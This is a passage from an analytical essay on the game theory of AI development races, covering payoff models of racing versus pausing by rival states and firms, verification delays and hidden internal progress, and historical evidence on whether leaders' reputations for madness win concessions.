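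Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 by yielding while the other races. To reflect the dangers they describe, they lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 1 is better than 0. It would become chicken only if a mutual race were worse than yielding. In a footnote, they lend some support to this possibility by noting that human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival.

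They say they are uncertain whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, and the answer to that question distinguishes chicken from the other games. They instead argue against racing on the grounds that no opponent is certain to race, and that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as advocates of racing expect. A slight lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival might steal the leading AI system or sabotage the data centers that run it. A smaller prize can change the game too. If the stakes are halved in the case where the risks are 5% and 10%, so that winning is worth 0.5 and losing −0.5, the average payoff is −0.025 for racing alone, −0.975 for pausing while the other side races, and −1 for each side if both race. This turns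 the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each side should pause whatever the other does.

In 2019, two participants in an online discussion described a situation that does fit chicken. They imagined two teams that had cut so many corners that one had a 99% chance of causing disaster and the other 98%. One participant suggested that the first team drop out and let the second finish at a risk of about 1%. The other participant agreed that backing down could be worthwhile, but said the contest would then resemble chicken, because each team would want its opponent to back down first. With q1 at 1% and q2 at 99%, the critical risk is about 9%, close to the 10% in the original table.

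The suggestion assumes that the remaining team would slow down once it had no competitor. If that team went ahead despite a 98% risk, dropping out would achieve almost nothing. The contest is a game of chicken only if each team trusts the other to be careful once it has no competitor.

A country that races alone also faces some dangers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a country came close to superintelligence, its adversaries might attack its data centers or chip factories because they feared for their survival. An adversary might attack even if it wasn't racing itself. They also warn that superintelligence could concentrate power within the winning country and undermine its democracy, which could happen whether one country raced or both did. These dangers raise both q1 and q2, and if q1 is high enough, nobody wants to race alone and the game cannot be chicken.

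### If losing is as bad as disaster

Katzke and Futerman start from the two assumptions that they think motivate the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude that the contest is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt.

They treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case for a state, alongside human extinction. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence because a 10% chance of the worst case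 is better than a 20% chance.

A state with these preferences would never yield to a rival that was certain to succeed. Suppose losing is worth −10 in the illustration, the same as disaster. Yielding then averages −10 however careful the rival is, and a mutual race cannot average less, because it offers at least some chance of winning. The game can be chicken only if a player would rather live under a rival's dominance than risk a disaster that kills everyone. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped develop the atomic bomb and took this view. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk destroying the atmosphere with the first test.

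Katzke and Futerman argue that the more each side prefers a joint pause to a mutual race, the less sure it needs to be that the other will pause. The two sides could therefore reach an agreement even if inspections were far from perfect.

### When one side is ahead

The examples so far treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues consider a leader and a laggard, each of which chooses between racing at a 15% risk of disaster and pausing to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses in their model can still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. Their analysis produces four possible "worlds":

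- in Safe Harmony, both states pause
- in Preemption, both race
- in Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable
- in Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races

Which world the states are in depends largely on how bad disaster would be compared with how good a safe win would be. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds. The states are in Preemption if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony if it is worse than that. A smaller prize lowers these thresholds and so makes pausing easier.

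Subversion looks like the outcome of a game of chicken because one side races and the other pauses. To see how it arises, suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Leader 0.88, laggard 0.12 | Leader 0.51, laggard 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 0.53, laggard −0.26 | Leader 0.45, laggard −0.20 |

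Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. The laggard's decision to race lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. But the leader would pause even if it didn't fear the laggard's resolve, so the laggard gains nothing by looking more reckless than it is.

These formulas never produce a game of chicken if disaster does any harm. For a state to want to race alone but yield to a racing rival, racing would have to improve its odds of winning by less than about 18%. An advantage that small is never worth a 15% risk of disaster, so the state would not want to race alone.

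This result depends heavily on how Roussel and colleagues calculate the risk. Only the winner's choice affects it, so the chance of disaster is 15% whether both states race or only one races and wins. A leader that pauses reduces the danger by making a cautious state more likely to win, rather than by ending a rivalry that makes both sides careless. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might later build its own superintelligence, which would change both the risk and each side's best choice.

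### Does the size of the disaster cancel out?

The finance scholar David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two players are close to AGI, and each must choose between deploying it first and being left behind. Tan argues that a worse potential disaster would not make either player more cautious, because both would suffer it no matter who deployed first.

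Let V be the value of safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of disaster and π the probability that the AGI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player left behind, −(1 − π)D

The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the player deploys if πV is greater than I. But deploying is better than nothing happening only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

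Suppose AGI is 90% likely to be safe, V is 3, I is 1 and D is 50. Deploying first has an average payoff of 2.7 − 5 − 1, or −3.3, and being left behind has one of −5. Each player therefore wants to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody did. With D at 500, the payoffs would be −48.3 and −50, and the choice would be the same. A worse disaster doesn't discourage either player from deploying, but it means they deploy at a loss in more cases.

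The cancellation depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the risk. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the illustration's terms, he assumes that q1 and q2 are equal, which makes chicken impossible.

But elsewhere in the model, AGI becomes safer the longer researchers spend on safety. If one player dropped out, the other would have less reason to hurry and might take more time. Suppose this raised the chance of safe AGI from 90% to 95%. Being left behind would then average −2.5, which is better than the −3.3 from deploying first. The size of the disaster would also matter again, because dropping out would prevent a disaster in one of every 20 cases. With D at 500, being left behind would average −25, compared with −48.3 from deploying first.

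Tan also leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. He assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival is accelerating, while Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race has begun. Where a joint pause is possible, the size of the disaster matters even if a second racer adds no risk. A bad enough disaster makes racing alone worse than pausing together, which turns the prisoner's dilemma in the LessWrong post into a stag hunt.

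The difference affects what to expect from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alerts everyone to the danger. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs themselves, for example through legal liability or a shared prize. But in the illustration with risks of 5% and 30%, a warning shot that doubled the perceived loss in a disaster, from 10 to 20, would be enough to make each side pause whatever the other did. Racing alone would then average −0.05, giving way to a racing rival −1.95, and both racing −6. Tan's prediction is sound for a player whose rival is certain to deploy and who can't influence how carefully the rival does so.

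### When the two sides see different risks

Developers act on the risks they perceive, which may differ. Suppose A thinks the risks are 5% and 10%, while B thinks they are 5% and 30%. A believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever B does. B believes it is in a game of chicken and will yield if it knows what A thinks. B yields because A is sincerely optimistic, so A doesn't need to bluff or commit itself to racing.

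Optimism doesn't help A if B sees a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because B would then race too if A did. To predict whether appearing reckless will work, A needs to know how dangerous B thinks it would be for one side to race alone and for both to race.

B may also think that A is less careful than B would be. Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra value a developer places on going first because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safe AGI, so in this case, the worse the disaster would be, the harder developers race. Tan mentions Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to the AI of OpenAI and Google.

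The same belief can stop B from yielding in the illustration. Suppose B still puts the risk at 30% if both race and 5% if B races alone, but comes to believe that A would be careless even without a competitor. Once B puts the risk from A racing alone above about 22%, B will race, because yielding is worse for it than a mutual race.

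## What does a rational developer do if it believes its rival will never stop?

In the original payoff table, a developer that is sure its rival will race should pause, because −1 is better than −10. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, a firm that is sure its rival will never stop keeps racing too, even though disaster is then certain. A firm that only strongly suspects this also keeps racing, so two firms that would both have been glad to stop can race until disaster comes.

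### How the race works

Two firms develop the same dangerous technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop, and then it can't start again. Its profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Advancing the frontier, meaning the more advanced of the two technologies, risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The trailing firm doesn't affect this risk, whether it is close behind or stopped long ago. Selling existing technology adds no risk either, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

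The paper's main example has no unit of time, but it is easier to follow in years. Scaling up raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's scaling lowers them at a rate of 0.25 a year. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives, so with a hazard of 0.5 a year, disaster would come after two years on average.

The firms' preferences depend on the hazard. Below 0.25 a year, both do better if both race than if both stop. Between 0.25 and 0.5, both would gain from a joint stop, but each would keep racing if the other stopped, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the same term in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which reported that no AI company could risk slowing down alone. Above 0.5, each firm would want to stop if the other did, and the game resembles a stag hunt.

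Some AI leaders have suggested that they would prefer to pause if their rivals did too. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would also pause, replied "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they can avoid the worst outcome without an agreement. Once the hazard reaches 0.5, either firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither races past that point. Both would still have preferred to stop together at 0.25.

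### What each course of action is worth

Fudenberg and Koh then consider a race that is already very dangerous, with a constant hazard of 1 a year. News that a firm has stopped now reaches its rival after a random delay. The table uses an average delay of two years (a news rate of 0.5) and a discount rate of 0.1 a year, and gives values in years' worth of current profits.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
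|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it learns this | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it learns this | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival races forever | 0.74 |

After a joint stop, profits continue at their current level, and discounting makes them worth 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. In a permanent race, profits grow at a rate of 0.25 a year (0.5 − 0.25), but discounting and the hazard reduce their expected value at a rate of 1.1 (0.1 + 1), so the race is worth 1 ÷ (1.1 − 0.25), or 1.18. A firm that stops alone gives up its own growth but still loses business to its rival and faces the same hazard, so stopping alone is worth 1 ÷ (1.1 + 0.25), or 0.74.

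The two values in between depend on how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. With an average delay of two years, disaster happens before the news arrives two times in three. Stopping first is therefore worth much less than stopping together, even if the rival is certain to stop once it finds out. Waiting to verify, which means racing on until the rival's stop is confirmed, is worth 5.45. This is more than stopping first is worth, because the waiting firm keeps growing while its rival stands still.

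### How much trust a stop requires

Each firm in the model may be a never-stop type, an idea that Fudenberg and Koh take from Kreps and Wilson's work on reputation. A firm that stops first gets 3.24 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if its rival is a never-stop type, compared with 1.18 from racing forever. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the rival is rational is above about 17%.

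Stopping at an agreed moment takes less trust, because a rational rival will stop at the same time. If p is the probability that the rival is rational, the firm gets 10 with probability p and 0.74 otherwise. If it instead secretly keeps racing while it waits to verify, it gets 5.45 if the rival is rational and 1.18 if it isn't. Stopping as agreed is therefore better if p is above about 9%.

These two thresholds divide the possible levels of trust into three zones:

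- **Low trust (below 9%).** Every equilibrium ends in disaster. Neither firm ever stops, even if both are rational.
- **Medium trust (9% to 17%).** There is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.
- **High trust (above 17%).** Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would do better to stop first. Stopping immediately still is one.

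Two rational firms can fail to stop even in the high-trust zone. The longer a firm hears nothing from its rival, the more it suspects that the rival will never stop. If each waits for the other to go first, both can lose the trust they need to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on how often this happens. If each firm starts out 50% likely to be rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4% of the time.

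Trust can't prevent a disaster if the rival really will never stop, because one such firm makes disaster certain whatever the other does. When each firm is 50% likely to be rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will never stop.

Similarly, low trust itself causes few disasters if the firms' beliefs are accurate. At p = 9%, both firms are rational less than 1% of the time, and otherwise a never-stop type would have caused disaster anyway. The result is more worrying if rational firms seem more reckless than they are, because their suspicion of each other can then cause a disaster that both wanted to avoid.

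The thresholds are also low because the danger is so great that a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. A smaller hazard makes racing more attractive, so firms need more trust before they will stop. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, with everything else unchanged, then by the formulas disaster would be certain whenever each firm thought its rival less than 38% likely to be rational. In up to 14% of cases, both firms would be rational and would race to disaster needlessly.

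### When a reckless rival makes a firm yield

A firm that is certain its rival will race forever should yield only if:

value of stopping alone > value of racing together

This is true in the original payoff table but false in *Racing to Ruin*, because 0.74 is less than 1.18. The paper proves that it is false for any numbers that fit the model's assumptions. In this model, as in some earlier ones, a second racer adds no danger, so a reckless rival only gives a firm a reason to race.

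An appendix to the paper drops that assumption and lets the hazard depend on how many firms are still racing, but only for the case where everyone knows that both firms are rational. In the worked example, a never-stop type is easy to add to that version. Let h1 be the hazard when one firm races and h2 the hazard when both do. Stopping alone is better than a mutual race if h2 − h1 is greater than 0.5, the growth rate a firm gives up by stopping. Racing alone is better than a joint stop if h1 is less than 0.5. The game is chicken only if both conditions hold, so h2 must be more than twice h1, just as q2 had to be more than twice q1 in the earlier illustration.

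For example, if h1 is 0.45 and h2 is 1, a firm gets 20 from racing alone, 10 from a joint stop, 1.25 from stopping alone and 1.18 from a mutual race. This is a game of chicken, but looking reckless would hardly ever work. If each firm had to choose once between stopping now and racing forever, its critical risk would be more than 99%, because racing would gain it 10 if the rival stopped and lose it only 0.07 if the rival raced.

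*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which yielding is clearly better than a mutual race. The risk is 2.3% if both sides keep to a 36-month pause and 80% if they race from the start. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival that broke out of the agreement. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader to respond, and at the paper's standard cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold until month 10.4. A rival with a reputation for recklessness would have the most to gain in the first six months, when everyone knows that the leader will not race.

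### Why faster news can first destroy cooperation

If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, it is easier for one of them to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But they also lose less by waiting to verify, which gives each firm a reason to break an agreement to stop at the same time. The table shows both effects in the example with a hazard of 1 a year.

| Average delay before news arrives | Disaster is certain if p is below | Racing forever is not an equilibrium if p is above |
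|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. With a four-year delay, they can both stop at an agreed moment, because a firm that waited for confirmation would probably face disaster first. With a delay of two years or one year, disaster is certain. Racing forever stops being an equilibrium only when the delay falls to about six months.

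With a one-year delay, stopping together is worth 1.51 on average, but a firm that expects its rival to stop on time can get 1.65 by waiting to verify. If both wait, neither will have a stop to verify. Stopping first would break the deadlock, but it is worth only 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing forever.

With a six-month delay in news, stopping first is worth 1.20, barely enough to justify it. The firms still can't stop at the same moment, because waiting to verify that the other has stopped is even more attractive than before. Cooperation is therefore weak, since one firm has to stop first and the other follow. The paper's upper limit on how often two rational firms race forever is about 90% with a six-month delay and still about 30% with instant news.

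Slow news does much less harm if both firms know that the other is rational. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 years. With a delay just under 15 years, disaster would come before the news about 15 times out of 16, but the small chance of reaching a safe joint stop is still enough to make stopping first worthwhile. The firms may keep racing for a while anyway, because each would rather the other stopped first.

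Anthropic's conditions for a pause, quoted by Lawfare, include each company being able to "verify that the others have actually stopped". The model suggests that the timing of this verification matters. If every company waits to see the others stop before stopping itself, none will stop. They could instead all stop on an agreed date, each taking the risk that the others won't, and then check before deciding whether to continue the pause.

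### A pause that a firm can end

A firm gives up less by pausing if it can start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months after *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. They also add a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Both firms are safe while the frontier is at or below the threshold. If the frontier goes above it, both are in danger until the threshold catches up, even if they have paused.

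Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behavior. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause or slow down. Once they are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.

Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would do as much damage in a race from the threshold as the actual, changing hazard. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Racing instead of pacing adds half of 2 − 1, or 0.5, to each firm's profit growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up half of 2, or 1, in profit growth. Only racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is below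 0.5, and only pacing is if it is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both are.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then sacrifice less growth by keeping to the threshold. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger, even if safety advances almost as fast as a firm can race.

### Is the leader's pause a concession?

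A leader that slows down while its rival races appears to be yielding. Whether it is depends on what the rival will do after catching up. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is at the safety threshold with a small lead of 0.1. The leader's payoffs, relative to its current rate of profit, are:

- 0.345 if it races
- 0.370 if it slows down and the follower joins it in pacing once they are level
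- 0.340 if it slows down, the follower keeps racing, and the leader starts racing again when they are level

The leader should give up its lead only to a follower that will slow down later. In this range, a follower loses by seeming reckless, because if the leader believes it will race forever, the leader races too and the follower never catches up. If the follower convinces the leader that it is racing only to draw level, the leader lets it catch up. The follower then has good reason to hurry, because a leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. A larger lead never makes the leader more willing to wait, so a distant follower may get no concession.

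Above the upper cutoff, the leader does concede something to a rival that will not slow down. With an effective hazard of 1.2, racing is worth 0.313 to the leader, while slowing down until the rival has almost caught up is worth nearly 0.322. The leader gains because, while it is ahead, it alone creates the danger and can remove it by keeping to the threshold. Once the rival catches up and races past the threshold, the leader's restraint no longer protects anyone, so the leader does better to start racing again. A reckless follower can therefore get the leader to give up its head start, but not to pause for good.

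### Progress that rivals cannot see

Both the leader's and the follower's promises to slow down have to be believable. Firms can support these promises with the threat that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when racing is the best response to a rival that races, this threat can sustain pacing if and only if pacing is worth more to the firms than a race.

The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its cheating. AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead for the whole lag. When its rival finds out and responds, both go at full speed, so the cheater keeps that lead until disaster strikes.

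How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. In the example above, with a constant hazard whenever the frontier is above the threshold, the formula gives these limits in the model's units of time:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A hazard of 1 or more makes racing unattractive even if it stays secret. At lower hazards, pacing depends on firms fearing a response, and they can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators embedded in the companies, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

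Shorter lags always help here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. Because both firms are known to be rational and are already pacing, neither is tempted to keep racing while it waits to find out whether the other has stopped. What rivals can see matters for other reasons too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in its own, increasing the risk. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when a player could break out, less stable.

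The model with hidden progress also assumes that an AI system creates neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. But a firm could lose control of a system it had never released, which would make secret racing dangerous from the start. A firm that understood this danger would be less tempted to cheat, but disaster could also happen before anyone noticed the cheating.

### What the two models leave out

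Both models have two identical firms that agree about how dangerous the technology is, so they leave out a firm that races because it thinks disaster is unlikely and a firm that is behind and has little to lose. The number of competitors and the size of the market may matter too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

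The results of *Racing to Ruin* also depend on the danger ending when both firms stop. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that reaching a given level of technology creates a permanent risk. Firms then respond to how fast the risk is growing, so a severe but constant danger does not make them stop. Higher background risk can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less to lose.

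The numbers in the example are illustrative, with disaster expected after one year of racing. They break one of the conditions stated in the July version of the paper, that the discount rate (here 0.1) should be higher than the rate at which joint racing raises profits (here 0.25). The payoffs are still finite because the hazard is so high.

Neither model includes bargaining. The firms can't share profits, compensate whoever stops first, or exchange threats and promises. A firm's type is fixed from the start, and a rational firm has no way to feign recklessness. In *Racing to Ruin* it would not want to, because a rival that believed it was reckless would keep racing. Proving that it was rational would be more useful, but it can only do that by stopping first, which leaves it with 0.74 instead of 1.18 if its rival never stops.

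## Have leaders with reckless reputations won more concessions?

Unlike the firms in these models, political leaders can pretend to be reckless, and several have tried. Richard Nixon gave the idea its best-known name in 1968, when he told his adviser H. R. Haldeman about his "Madman Theory". He wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to stop the war, and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to beg for peace within two days.

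In October 1969 Nixon secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Soviet policy on Vietnam did not change, and the political scientists Seitz and Talmadge (2020) explain why in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*. Nixon knew that the public and American allies would disapprove, so the alert involved forces that could escape their notice, whether or not those forces had anything to do with an attack on Vietnam. Soviet policymakers later told interviewers that they had seen the changes but had no idea what they meant. According to Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, there is some evidence that they took the alert as a warning about their border conflict with China.

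The alert was dangerous. The US Strategic Air Command had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules, and Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found several safety lapses, including a near-accident with a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons. Nixon therefore ran a risk of disaster that his opponents couldn't interpret. Latham (2026), in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, writes that the alert does seem to have reinforced Soviet caution, but agrees that it did not end the war.

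A clearer signal might have failed too, because the Soviets knew Nixon as a shrewd politician. One Soviet official recalled that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions through alerts and leaks. As vice president, Nixon had himself watched Khrushchev pound the table and turn red at a meeting in Moscow in 1959, and concluded that it was all for show.

### Reputations for madness in military disputes

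One failed bluff is weak evidence about leaders whom others actually consider mad. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2020), the political scientist Roseanne McManus ran the first large statistical test of whether such a reputation helps. She measured each leader's reputation by the words for madness in news reports about them, and classed it as strong, slight or absent. She compared it with what happened the following year, so that a dispute could not create the reputation meant to explain it.

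Her test of general deterrence, which means discouraging others from starting a dispute at all, uses 62,384 observations. Each covers two countries in one year and records whether the first started a militarized dispute with the second by threatening, displaying or using force. The first country did so in 0.7% of observations. The second country's leader had a slight reputation for madness in about 12% of observations and a strong one in only 0.5%.

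Other countries started disputes more often with leaders who had a reputation for madness. If a country would otherwise have a 0.7% chance of facing a dispute with a particular rival in a given year, McManus's estimates imply a chance of about 1.1% if its leader has a slight reputation for madness and about 6% if the reputation is strong. The effect of a strong reputation remains when she controls for how many disputes each leader has recently started, uses only news sources from outside the United States, or compares leaders in otherwise similar situations.

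It is harder to tell whether the reputation itself causes the attacks, because leaders whom journalists call mad may also be building weapons or threatening neighbors in ways that her controls miss. A few leaders also strongly influence the result. Saddam Hussein of Iraq appears in 12 of the 20 observations that affect the deterrence estimates most, and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia appears in another four.

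McManus's second test covers crisis bargaining, which begins once a country has started a dispute. She recorded whether the target responded with military action in 759 disputes, since such a response suggests that the country that started the dispute had failed to get its way peacefully. Targets responded this way 42% of the time. In a dispute with that average chance of a military response, the chance rises to about 59% if the leader who started it has a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation has no clear effect on average.

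Only about 15 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation, so this result is much less certain than the one on deterrence. The effect is about half as large and no longer statistically significant when McManus leaves out quoted words. It disappears when she measures reputation over five or ten years instead of one.

Military power also matters. McManus made a coding error in her measure of relative power, and her published correction changed this part of the findings. The table applies the corrected estimates to a target that would otherwise resist 42% of the time. The columns show the share of the two countries' combined military capability held by the country that started the dispute.

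| Reputation of the leader who started the dispute | With 20% of capability | With 80% of capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| Slight | 15% | 39% |
| Strong | 38% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness helps leaders of militarily weaker countries, and the benefit is statistically significant when the country has less than about 40% of the combined capability. A strong reputation hurts leaders of powerful countries most. McManus concludes that the leaders who gain aren't the people most of us would call madmen.

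### Why opponents resist

McManus's explanation is a commitment problem. A leader who seems willing to fight over anything can make believable threats but not a believable promise to stop once the other side gives in. Schelling described this as the problem of assurance. It should be worse when the threatener is powerful, since a strong country can more easily attack again after winning a concession. The results for crisis bargaining fit that prediction.

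The results differ for deterrence, where a reputation for madness does more harm to weak countries than to strong ones. McManus suggests that the commitment problem may matter more between countries already in conflict. A simpler possibility is that attacking a feared leader is more attractive when the leader's country is too weak to put up much resistance.

A threat can fail if its target expects that yielding will bring more demands. In the original payoff table, yielding loses a player 1 and disaster loses it 10, which is 9 worse, so the critical risk is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose that each time a player yields, there is an 80% chance that the rival makes another demand of the same size. A player who always yields will face five demands on average and lose 5. Disaster is then only 5 worse than yielding, so the player's critical risk rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. If the chance of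 another demand is 90%, the player can expect to lose 10 by yielding, as much as in a disaster, and no threat will make it yield.

Some states respond to a leader's strong reputation for madness by seeking a nonaggression pact, in which countries promise not to attack each other. Research using McManus's measure links strong reputations for madness to the formation of these pacts, but finds no such link for moderate reputations. The link is weaker for states that are far from the leader or have more allies. The leaders may want these pacts too, because a pact can make them less isolated and help them look more reliable.

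### Mad about one issue or about everything

The commitment problem should be less serious if a leader seems extreme about only one thing. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus classifies perceived madness in two ways. The first is whether leaders seem to calculate rationally from extreme preferences, such as indifference to the harm war causes, or to act without weighing the consequences, for example in anger. The second is whether the madness seems limited to certain issues and circumstances or part of the leader's character. She predicts the effect of each combination and illustrates it with a case.

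| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited to certain situations** | Helpful: Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin |
| **Part of the leader's character** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein before the Iraq War | Harmful: Muammar Qaddafi in the 1980s |

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called him "half mad" and was certain that refusing would mean war. But Hitler also assured Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain told colleagues he believed it. McManus suspects that Chamberlain overstated his trust to win support for a deal. If he did, the people he was persuading probably cared whether Hitler's ambitions were limited. Britain and France gave way,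 and within six months Hitler had occupied Prague.

Khrushchev did less well with a reputation for losing his temper. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept new terms for Berlin, which they understood as a threat of war. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler", and the British government wanted to make concessions. President Eisenhower also saw some danger of war, but he accepted it because he thought retreating would badly damage America's position in the world. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959. In terms of chicken, the same impression of Khrushchev put the danger of war above Britain's critical risk but below America's.

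McManus argues that extreme preferences are more useful than bad temper because an opponent who would give in if war were certain may still defy a leader who only might start one.

Officials in the George W. Bush administration believed Saddam Hussein would always want more. A British intelligence profile from 2002 described him as a rational "political calculator", but also as a risk-taker driven to expand his power. McManus argues that this perception helps explain why the United States chose to overthrow him instead of trying to deter him. The Reagan administration likewise responded to Qaddafi with air strikes on Libya in 1986. The United States was far stronger than either country, and McManus acknowledges that this must have influenced its decisions to attack.

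The four cases were chosen to fit the four categories, so they can show that the typology is plausible but can't test it. Still, the typology may explain why the average effects in the statistical study look so poor. News reports that simply call a leader crazy don't distinguish between limited and unlimited madness, and journalists may most often say this about leaders who seem mad about everything.

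### Can a leader create the impression?

Seitz and Talmadge think that deliberate attempts to appear reckless rarely succeed. Their 2020 article names three obstacles. Opponents may miss or misread the signal, disbelieve it, or believe it but doubt that giving in will help. Khrushchev faced the first two. Early in the Berlin crisis he moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city, but American intelligence largely missed them. In 1961 he ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built, but he had already settled for walling off West Berlin by the time it exploded in late October.

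Khrushchev's manner made an impression on John F. Kennedy. After their summit in Vienna in June 1961, Kennedy recalled that when he told Khrushchev a nuclear exchange would kill seventy million people in ten minutes, Khrushchev looked at him as if to say, "So what?" But according to Seitz and Talmadge, Khrushchev soon realized that his approach had made Kennedy more determined.

Allies can also weaken the effect of a reckless reputation. In 1950, after President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington within days to talk him out of using them. Truman eventually promised to consult Britain before any nuclear strike. Allies may work against a threat if they aren't consulted, but consulting them may force the leader to soften it.

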